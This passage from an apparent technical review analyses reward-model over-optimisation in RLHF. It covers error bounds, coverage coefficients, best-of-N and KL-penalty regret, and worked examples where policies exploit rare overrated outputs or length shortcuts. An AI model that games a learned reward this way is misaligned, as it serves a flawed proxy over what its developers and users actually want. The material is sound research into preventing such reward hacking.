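Luo and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the preference probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose and became more variable as the replaced share grew. In a second simulation, performance improved and then worsened as network size increased, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result.

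### Measured learning curves

The theorems concern squared error in the reward, which experimenters rarely measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that this error usually can't be observed directly from preference labels. Published curves instead show accuracy or logistic loss on held-out comparisons.

A large drop in reward error may barely change the loss. When two responses have nearly equal scores, an error of e in the gap between them raises the expected loss by only about e²/8. In the linear example with 4,000 features, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million cuts the typical error by two-thirds but lowers the loss by less than 0.02. Most of the remaining loss comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model can remove.

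*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, reports accuracy curves for reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained on about 140,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both data and model size, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. Under a 1/M law, each doubling should bring about half the gain of the previous one. The steady gains therefore suggest a slower rate, closer to the neural theory than to the linear theorem. They can't continue forever, because noise in the labels limits accuracy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

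*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of a 1.1% gain in accuracy each time the data doubles, up to 65,000 examples. In its own tests on four datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples, the benefit of more data depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, a broader benchmark, extra data often did not help and sometimes lowered the score.

In *WorldPM*, a much larger study from Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and used votes as preference labels. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass over the data and tested them on other kinds of comparison throughout training. The results fell into three groups.

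- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with inserted factual errors, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data for all three sizes.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, whatever the size of the model.

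The reward models' accuracy on new StackExchange pairs kept improving, so the third result doesn't show that they had stopped learning. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test annotators want different things. The models relied less on length as training continued, while some of the annotators favoured longer answers. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. Even with that adjustment, more data didn't steadily improve the results, and the team doesn't explain why.

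The reward model learned some StackExchange pairs much faster than others. Where voters had preferred the longer answer, its accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about the same. Where they had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model first learned to favour longer answers, which worked for most pairs, and much of the later training went into learning the exceptions. A policy that pads its answers exploits this shortcut, so the slower improvement on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred matters more for over-optimisation.

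### Why a second pass can make things worse

More data usually helps, but training repeatedly on the same data can increase the reward model's error. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third once.

In that single comparison, the third response wins with probability 0.27. If it does, the logistic loss keeps falling however far the third response's score rises above the first's, so fully minimising the loss gives the third response an infinite lead because of one unlucky label. If the first response wins instead, its lead becomes infinite, which is also wrong but less harmful.

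Stopping early avoids this. When all scores start equal, one step of training on the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. The first response has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one more, so the first response's score is far ahead after that step. Frequent comparisons dominate early training, and rare ones have their full effect only later. When training a large network, there may be thousands of rare comparisons, and fitting them all means fitting their noise.

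The example is consistent with the 2023 theorem, which rules out infinite scores by limiting the size of the weights. But a large limit makes γ very small and the guarantee weak, and neural reward models often have no explicit limit.

After each training pass, iterative data smoothing moves every label part of the way towards the probability that the current reward model predicts. When a pair is compared often, the model's scores match the observed win rate before the labels have moved far. The scores for a rarely compared pair have barely changed by then, so the model still predicts about 50%, and the label drifts towards that value until a single unlucky comparison has lost most of its influence.

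The method depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with one pair, the only fixed point is a label of one half and a score gap of zero. Training for too long would therefore erase what the model had learned about frequent pairs too.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes of ordinary training. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. In PPO against the ordinary reward models, the gold reward declined within a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed ones it kept rising. The comparison may overstate the benefit of smoothing, because the researchers also found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model after each pass, which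 by itself helps prevent overfitting.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, four passes over the data did not cause this harm, possibly because the labels were noise-free, so there were no wrong ones to memorise.

### Average, worst-case and high-reward error

The average error ε² describes only the distribution that supplied the comparisons. In the linear model, the worst-case error (the largest error on any response) falls at the same rate as the typical error if every feature varies, but it may start many times higher, as with the tables. If some feature never varies, the worst-case error may not fall at all. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which, for any number of comparisons, the response with the highest estimated score is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best. Pessimistic estimation, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly,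 avoids this failure.

Optimisation depends most on the reward model's error among high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. They give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and their scores lie close together. Close scores would lower accuracy even if the errors in those scores were no larger than elsewhere.

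Comparisons between two excellent responses can be very rare. Suppose both responses in each pair are random draws from the reference policy. The chance that both are in the top 0.1%, roughly the level that best-of-1,000 selects, is one in a million, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons will probably contain no such pair. It will contain about 200 pairs with one excellent response and one ordinary one, but the two often differ so much in quality that the comparison gives little information about which excellent responses are better than others.

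Shared features reduce the problem, since a reward model can apply what it learned from ordinary answers to excellent ones. Without them, only about M/N² of the M preference pairs would be useful for judging responses at the level that best-of-N selects. For a fixed N, the error on those responses would still fall as M grows. If N grew in proportion to the square root of M, the number of useful pairs would stay the same, and the error on the selected responses would not fall even as the average error went to zero.

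## How can a small average error become a large loss after optimisation?

Most theorems about over-optimisation depend on an inequality that relates a reward model's average error, ε², to its error on the responses of an optimised policy.

### Carrying the error over to a new policy

Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, so that e is positive when the reward model overrates a response. On a given prompt, the average proxy reward of a policy π exceeds its average gold reward by exactly

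E_π[e] = Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y|x) turns this into an average over the reference policy's responses:

E_π[e] = Σ π_ref(y|x) · w(y) · e(x, y), where w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

The weight w(y) is the number of times likelier the response has become. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

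|E_π[e]| ≤ √C · ε, where C = E_ref[w²].

Here ε is the typical error on the reference policy's responses, assuming that the comparisons came from that policy. The coverage coefficient C equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. C is also the average of w over the new policy's responses. If the policy hasn't moved, C is 1. If it now gives only responses from a group that had a total probability of 1% under the reference policy, in the same proportions as before, C is 100 and the average error can be up to ten times ε.

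For best-of-N, the selected response's rank u has density N·u^(N−1), so C = N²/(2N−1), or about N/2 for large N. The multiplier √C is about 7.1 at N = 100 and 71 at N = 10,000.

The bound is exact only when e is proportional to w, meaning that the reward model most overrates the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. Selecting for high scores tends to favour overrated responses, but exact proportionality would still require a very unlikely pattern of errors.

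A limit on KL divergence does not limit C, which can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. The KL divergence is never more than log C, but this only gives C a minimum, which is about 22,000 for a policy at 10 nats. Suppose a policy moves a thousandth of its probability onto responses that used to have a total probability of 10⁻¹². The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, while C is about a million. The bound on the loss is very loose here, because if rewards have a limited range, a policy that leaves 999 of every 1,000 responses as before can't have lost much.

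Tang and colleagues extend the inequality to cases where users' prompts differ from the labelled ones. The multiplier is then at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root-mean-square ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in the labelled data. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 10% of users' prompts, and nothing else about the prompts differs, the factor is 1.35. For best-of-100, this raises the multiplier from 7.1 to 9.6. If the labelled data contain no medical questions, the factor is infinite. The policy factor is the value of √C at the worst prompt, so a single prompt on which the policy has moved a long way can make the bound very loose for all of them.

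The full theorem concerns the gap between the proxy objective measured in a test and the true objective. It has further terms for the limited number of test prompts and responses, and for clipping, a common way to stabilise the KL penalty. Testing on more prompts shrinks the sampling terms but does not change √C · ε. A developer can therefore measure the proxy reward very precisely and still not know how far it is from the gold reward.

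### One bad output in 10,000

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs is bad. A bad output has a gold reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1. The reward model scores all other outputs correctly, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. In a test set of 10,000 comparisons, about two would contain a bad output, so the flaw could lower accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points.

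Best-of-N returns a bad output whenever at least one of the N draws is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.9999^N.

| N | Chance of returning a bad output | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Upper bound on the gap, √C · ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

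The gold reward peaks near N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is lower than for a single random draw, even though the reward model is wrong about only one output in 10,000. The true gap between proxy and gold reward equals the chance of returning a bad output. The bound is about seven times this gap at N = 100 but only 12% above it at N = 10,000.

The bound is tighter at N = 10,000 because the worst flaw depends on N. For a fixed ε, best-of-N loses the most when the reward model overrates about one response in N by ε√N. At N = 100, the worst case is a reward model that overrates 1% of responses by 0.1, and at N = 10,000 it is roughly the model in the table. A real reward model's errors are fixed, so they can't be the worst possible at every N.

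Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can fail more abruptly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which good outputs have a gold and proxy reward of 0, while rare bad ones have a gold reward of −1 and a proxy reward above 0. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β), where γ is its lead in proxy reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If γ = 1 and one output in 10,000 is originally bad, as before, the optimised policy gives a bad output 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2. Halving β to 0.1 raises that to 69%, and halving it again raises it to more than 99.99%. The change happens around β = γ / log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a bad output. A developer who lowers the penalty in steps could therefore go in a single step from a policy that looks fine to one that mostly gives bad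 outputs.

### From the gap to regret

The gap between proxy and gold isn't yet the loss that matters, which is the regret compared with some better policy π*. Let G be a policy's average gold reward and P its average proxy reward. For an optimised policy π̂,

G(π*) − G(π̂) = [G(π*) − P(π*)] + [P(π*) − P(π̂)] + [P(π̂) − G(π̂)].

If π̂ has the highest proxy reward of all the policies considered, the middle bracket is zero or negative. Applying the inequality to the outer brackets gives

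regret ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) · ε.

The first term accounts for good responses that the reward model underrates, and the second for poor responses that it overrates. The optimiser's choice of policy isn't known before training, so a guarantee made in advance has to allow for the C of every policy it might choose. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves bounds of this kind for two algorithms. The greedy algorithm picks the response with the highest estimated reward and requires the data to cover every policy that could result. The pessimistic algorithm only requires the data to cover π*, the policy it is compared with, but it is harder to implement.

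With a KL penalty, the bound can depend on ε² instead of ε. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure regret in the penalised objective, gold reward minus β times the KL divergence, and prove that it is at most

W · Var(e) / (2β).

Var(e) is the variance of the error on the labelled distribution, which is at most ε². W is the largest factor by which any policy on a path from the proxy's optimum to the gold reward's optimum makes any response likelier than it is in the labelled data. The square appears because the ideal policy is at a smooth maximum, where a small step in any direction causes a loss proportional to the square of the step.

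Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty. If both rewards range from 0 to 1 and the labels come from the reference policy, W is at most exp(1/β). With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the regret is below 0.00014. At β = 0.1, W can reach 22,000 and the bound is 11, far larger than the range of the rewards. The theorem is therefore useful for policies that stay close to the reference, but not for those that move far from it.

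### A loss that no method can avoid

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. The method may draw as many responses as it likes from the reference policy and look up their probabilities and proxy rewards, but it has no access to the gold reward. They prove that for any such method, and for any C from 16 up to the largest value a policy can have, there is a case in which

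regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

In that case, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is at most ε², and the better policy's coverage coefficient is at most C.

A small example shows where √C · ε comes from. Suppose there are two groups of responses, each with a probability of 1% under the reference policy, and the reward model gives both the same high score. One group is better than its score by 0.1, but the method has no way to tell which. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1², so ε is 0.01. A policy that always answers from the better group has C = 100 and gains the extra 0.1. Any other method has to guess, and in at least one of the two possible cases it will miss at least half of that gain on average. That loss of at least 0.05 is half of √C · ε or more, which is above the theorem's lower bound of a quarter.

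In this example, the method never chooses a response worse than its score. It loses only because the reward model scores an excellent response too low. The lower bound therefore shows that an imperfect reward model limits how close anyone can get to the best policy, not that optimisation must eventually make a policy worse. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so the bound can't be raised by more than that factor.

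### Where the best N comes from

Best-of-N generally falls short of this limit. Huang and colleagues' main theorem about it covers rewards between 0 and R, with R at least 1, and any policy π* with coverage coefficient C. If N is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε), then up to a constant factor

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses. Imitating a policy that makes some response m times as likely as the reference policy does takes roughly m draws from the reference policy. N draws can therefore imitate π* except on responses that π* makes more than about N / log(R/ε) times as likely. The average of w under π* is C, so by Markov's inequality those responses make up at most a share C · log(R/ε) / N of π*'s output, and each can reduce the reward by at most R.

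The second term is the loss from overrated responses. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the change-of-measure inequality bounds this term by √N · ε.

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting them equal gives the best N, up to a constant:

N ≈ (R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

The regret is then about (R · C · ε² · log(R/ε))^(1/3). If R = 1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constants are set to 1, the best number of draws, N, is about 280 and the regret is about 0.17. Reducing the typical error, ε, to 0.001 raises the best N to about 1,700 and lowers the regret to 0.04. A tenfold reduction in error therefore raises the best N only about sixfold, which adds about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. The absolute figures mean little because the constants are unknown, but the ratios do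 not depend on them.

The decline at large N can really occur. For any N and any ε up to 1/4, Huang and colleagues construct a case where C is close to constant and the regret of best-of-N is at least √N · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that, for every choice of N, there is a case where the regret is at least about ε^(2/3). That bound shrinks more slowly than the lower limit for all methods, which is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, for instance, ε^(2/3) is 0.01. Best-of-N has this weakness because it can find better responses only by drawing more, and more draws also make it more likely that one of them is badly overrated.

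Best-of-N does much better if C_max, the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response, is small. With N around C_max · log(R/ε), the regret is at most about √(C_max · ε² · log(R/ε)), which is close to the best that any method can guarantee. C_max can be far larger than C, but the two are equal when answers are simply right or wrong and π* is the reference policy restricted to right answers. In that case, π* makes every right answer likelier by the same factor, one divided by the reference policy's success rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why best-of-N did nearly as well as their own algorithm on mathematics questions when they tuned N.

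*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that stays finite as N grows. The bound replaces the average error with the largest error on any response, multiplied by a factor that grows as the top-scoring responses become rarer. For very large N, twice the largest error is a better limit, since the regret can't exceed the sum of the errors on the two responses compared. Neither limit helps much in practice, because a reward model with a tiny average error can be completely wrong about a few responses. In the example with one bad output in 10,000, the largest error is 1, which is the whole range of rewards.

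### When a low training error is enough

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which datasets could rule out such failures. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with expected error below a chosen limit on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below another limit.

The first result is that if the data distribution gives every possible response some probability, however small, a strict enough error limit makes it safe. But the required limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest response. A language model gives most possible texts a probability so close to zero that no realistic amount of training would reach the required accuracy.

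If the error limit is fixed first, many ordinary data distributions are unsafe, because a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy's responses are rare enough in it. A reward model can then give those responses the highest scores, score everything else correctly, and keep its expected error within the limit. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data contain many harmful answers with low scores, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so a reward model could score that style highly with almost no effect on its measured error.

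Careful data collection can't always solve this, because no data distribution is safe when there are enough distinct ways for an answer to be bad. Suppose the limit on expected error is 1% of the reward range, and harmful answers come in 200 styles that don't overlap. In any dataset, at least one style makes up no more than 0.5% of the data, so a reward model can be completely wrong about that style and still meet the limit.

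A KL penalty makes these failures harder to produce but doesn't rule them out. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the result for standard RLHF, with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. If every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the optimised policy can have high regret even when the reward model predicts choices between the reference policy's responses almost perfectly.

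Under the exponential tilt, a response with reference probability p takes up half of the optimised policy's output when the reward model scores it about β · log(1/p) above the rest. At β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻¹², that is a lead of only 2.8. If the lead is entirely a mistake, it adds less than 10⁻¹¹ to the mean squared error. Rarer flaws are much easier to miss because their contribution to this error shrinks almost in proportion to p, but they are only slightly harder to exploit because the lead they need grows only with log(1/p).

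The argument changes if the scores have a limited range. If they must lie between 0 and 1, then at β = 0.1 optimisation can make a response at most about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the reference policy. Bad outputs with a combined reference probability of one in a million could therefore make up at most about 2% of the policy's output. A penalty can guarantee such a limit when developers cap the scores, but to calculate it they need to know the combined reference probability of all bad outputs, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

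Fluri and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. Their analysis treats reward learning as a black box, so a dataset counts as unsafe even if training would almost never produce the harmful reward model. They suggest that the mismatch between error and regret could explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse), but leave open how often it causes them in practice.

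### Covering features instead of responses

All these bounds allow the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong about an unfamiliar response. They don't account for how the model can generalise from features that the response shares with familiar ones.

Li and colleagues prove an end-to-end result that relies on this. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the policy is an exponential tilt with weights adjusted by training on n prompts. They assume feature coverage, meaning that the features of any response can be built from directions that vary in training, apart from a remainder no larger than about 1/n. The policy then falls short of the ideal by at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound. The number of features doesn't appear in the rate, though the constant can be large if training covers some directions much more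 weakly than others. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall followed the predicted rate.

However, n is the number of prompts, not comparisons. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every response is available, so their method never learns a reward model, and optimisation has no gap between proxy and gold reward to widen. With enough training prompts covering every direction, the weights that are best on those prompts are exactly the true ones, which could not happen with noisy comparisons. The result shows that a policy can generalise from limited prompts, but not that it can safely optimise a learned reward.

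The benefit of shared features also applies to learned rewards. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of features, and the features are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, with mean zero and variance one. Best-of-N shifts the average features only in the direction of the proxy's weights, by 2.5 standard deviations at N = 100 and 3.9 at N = 10,000. The average error is then at most 2.5ε and 3.9ε, compared with 7.1ε and 71ε under the general bound. The multiplier grows roughly with √(2 log N) instead of √(N/2), because errors in a few thousand weights can't be concentrated on one response in 10,000.

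Real reward models probably lie between the extremes, because a neural network may also have learned patterns, such as a particular phrase or layout, that affect the scores of only a few responses.

### How pessimistic the bounds are for real models

Huang and colleagues ran experiments that give some idea of how much the worst-case results overstate the danger. They drew about 20,000 responses to each question from several language models and used four publicly available reward models to select among the responses. The gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from a single draw to best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

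| Language model | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |

At N = 8,192, √C is 64. If the scores could be put on the same 0-to-1 scale as accuracy, a typical error of only 0.016 would make the bound on the gap cover the whole range. The real reward models almost certainly had larger errors, yet three of the four improved every language model. The weakest reward model lowered every language model's accuracy below that of a single draw, so over-optimisation can do serious harm at this N.

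The reward models in the table differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ε. A gain at N = 8,192 also doesn't rule out a higher peak at some smaller N. Aminian and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small test with a 1-billion-parameter language model and prompts from a dataset about safety weaknesses. Quality fell at large N with a weak reward model, but not with ArmoRM.

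Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately for one GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave the highest score to a correct answer, so with enough draws, best-of-N would always choose a correct answer to that problem, whatever the average error. They conclude that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

Mean squared error is a crude guide partly because it ignores whether a score is too high or too low. If a reward model scores a terrible answer below its true reward, ε² rises but the optimised policy is no worse. An equally large mistake in the other direction could give that answer the highest score. Two reward models with the same ε can therefore support very different amounts of optimisation, and the bounds have to allow for the worse of them.

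## How much optimisation can a given number of comparisons support?

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so it supports more optimisation. Combining a convergence rate with a coverage bound gives a formula for the KL budget that M comparisons can guarantee. A separate argument from 2026 puts an upper limit on what any method can gain from M comparisons. Both give budgets that grow with the logarithm of M, but for different reasons.

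### From a convergence rate to a KL budget

Suppose the reward model's mean squared error falls as ε² = M^(−s). Here s is the exponent of the convergence rate (not the smoothness of the reward), so s = 1 for a linear reward on fixed features. By the coverage bound of Huang and colleagues, best-of-N loses at most about √(N·ε²) to overrated responses. That loss stays below a tolerated amount τ as long as

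√(N · M^(−s)) ≤ τ, which means N ≤ τ² · M^s.

For large N, the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the guaranteed budget is

K ≈ s · log M − 2 log(1/τ) − 1.

The table sets all unknown constants to 1 and tolerates a loss of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparisons, M | Exponent, s | Largest guaranteed N | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 8.2 nats |
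| 10,000 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 10 | 1.4 nats |

With s = 1/2 and 10,000 comparisons, the guarantee covers only N = 1, which is no optimisation. At s = 1/7, the slowest of the neural rates for a reward with ten inputs, even N = 10 would require 10^21 comparisons.

Setting the constants to 1 makes the linear case look better than it is. With 4,000 features and mostly close choices, ε² is roughly 8,000/M instead of 1/M. That lowers the budget by log 8,000, or 9 nats, at every M, so a million comparisons would support about one draw instead of 10,000. The constant doesn't change the budget's growth rate, which is about 2.3 · s nats for each tenfold increase in M.

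These figures come from a worst-case bound, not from measurements. They give the amount of optimisation that is safe whatever the reward model's errors look like, and far more is safe with many real reward models.

The best N, which minimises Huang and colleagues' regret bound, grows more slowly with data than the largest guaranteed N. It grows like ε^(−2/3), which is M^(s/3), and the regret then falls like M^(−s/3). At s = 1, a hundred times more data raises the largest guaranteed N a hundredfold but the best N only 4.6-fold, which adds 1.5 nats instead of 4.6. If a developer always uses the largest guaranteed N, the loss from overrated responses stays the same as the data grow, whereas using the best N puts some of the extra accuracy into reducing that loss.

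### The same calculation for RL with a KL penalty

For RL, the penalty strength β takes the place of N. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare two exponential tilts, one for the gold reward and one for the proxy. If both rewards have a range of 1, their theorem implies that using the proxy loses at most

(exp(1/β) / β) · sd(gold) · ε

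of gold reward, where sd(gold) is the standard deviation of the gold reward under the reference policy. The exponential is the largest factor by which the tilt can make any response likelier.

Since ε shrinks like M^(−s/2), 1/β can grow only about as fast as (s/2) · log M without raising the guaranteed loss. The tilt's KL divergence is at most 1/β, so it too can grow only logarithmically with M. With s = 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, 10,000 comparisons allow β = 0.37, which limits the divergence to at most 2.7 nats, and a million allow β = 0.22, which limits it to at most 4.5 nats.

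Some of this data requirement depends on how the developer optimises. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, for the penalised objective, the data needed to reach a loss of δ grow only like 1/δ. The proof relies on the penalty to limit how much likelier any response can become, and that limit is exponential in 1/β. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that the data requirements of earlier algorithms without pessimism scale exponentially worse with 1/β. A pessimistic method can therefore support a weaker penalty with the same data.

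A logarithmic budget also assumes that the reward model may be badly wrong about a few rare responses. If the true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of independent, normally distributed features, the error on best-of-N's choices is at most about √(2 log N) · ε. The condition for a loss below τ becomes

log N ≤ τ² · M^s / 2.

The budget now grows as a power of M. At s = 1 and τ = 0.1, with constants again set to 1, 10,000 comparisons would support 50 nats and a million would support 5,000. The growth is logarithmic if the errors can concentrate on rare responses, and a power of M if they must spread over features that many responses share.

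### A limit on what any method can gain

Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) ask how much gold reward any method could gain from M comparisons within a budget of K nats, leaving aside the reward model's error. Their theory treats optimisation as choosing from a collection of independent random rewards.

There are n possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is an admissible answer to a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. (Here p no longer means a number of features.) The dataset contains M labelled pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or future prompts. The reference policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy picks an admissible response after seeing the labels, and its average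 divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

The theorem is that the optimised policy's average gold reward exceeds μ by at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Suppose M is 100,000 and p is 0.01. The comparisons involve up to 200,000 responses, of which about 2,000 could answer a new prompt. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so no policy can gain more than 3.9σ, however far it moves from the reference. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another.

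### Why the limit holds

The bound combines two limits, one from the divergence budget and one from the data. The first is the ceiling of σ√(2K) that holds even for a perfect reward model. Its proof starts from a general inequality. For any function f and any two distributions P and Q,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

Let P describe the optimised policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds μ. Because the reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the bound smallest gives the ceiling.

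Aouad and colleagues trace this square root to *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which studies analysts who compute many estimates and report the most striking one. The bias in the reported estimate is at most σ√(2I), where I measures how much the choice of estimate depends on the estimates' values. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the √K ceiling for language models whose rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution.

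For the exponential tilt, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact formula. The tilt satisfies log(π/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging both sides under each policy and subtracting gives

gain = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

When rewards are normally distributed, each divergence equals σ²/(2β²) and the gain is exactly σ√(2K), so the first limit is reachable with a perfect reward model. For other reward distributions, the gain may fall well below that limit.

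The second limit comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M of them. Since rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. A policy can gain only by choosing admissible responses that appear in the dataset, and it can't do better than the best of those. There are at most 2pM of them on average. Let Z be the best one's lead over μ, or zero if none has a lead. Adding up the contributions of the individual responses gives

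E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2),

and choosing the best t, as before, gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second half of the proof does not depend on the labels' values, so the same limit would apply even if annotators reported the exact gold reward of all 2M responses. The logarithm of M arises here because more data provides more known responses to choose from, not because more data reduces errors, as in the coverage calculation. The convergence rate therefore does not affect this limit.

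*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model, in which an agent maximises a proxy as far as its environment allows. It proves that for this to be safe, the proxy must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. This lower bound is proportional to 1/p, where p is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. If safety requires an average reward of 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary objective would reliably give about 0.01, the proxy needs at least 2.3/p bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so if p is one in a million, at least 2.3 million comparisons are necessary. In both models, how much optimisation the data can support depends on the product pM.

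### How close a policy can come to the limit

To show that the limit is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that suits their purpose. They take m = √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair once. If the labels have no noise, this reveals the full ranking of the m responses. For each prompt, the optimised policy draws about e^K of the admissible ones at random and returns the one with the highest rank. This is best-of-N with a perfect ranking, and its divergence is at most K. When K and p√M are large, the gain is at least about

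σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))).

For a fixed p and very large M, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the upper bound is 5.2σ. The construction ranks 774 responses, and the best of 774 normal draws is on average about 3.2σ above the mean.

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it won. The upper bound is unchanged, and the lower bound keeps its form with a smaller constant that depends on the noise. The loss from ranking errors tends to zero as M grows. When the noise scale equals σ, the proof's very loose estimate of that loss falls below one standard deviation only after roughly 10^70 comparisons, but the actual loss should be far smaller. With 774 responses, a rough calculation puts the typical error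 in a top response's estimated reward at about 0.2σ.

In this model, the gain depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Most preference datasets use each response in only one comparison, so they record whether it won but don't distinguish one winner from another. A winner's expected reward is 0.56σ above the mean, so the gain from separate pairs cannot exceed 0.56σ, however large M is.

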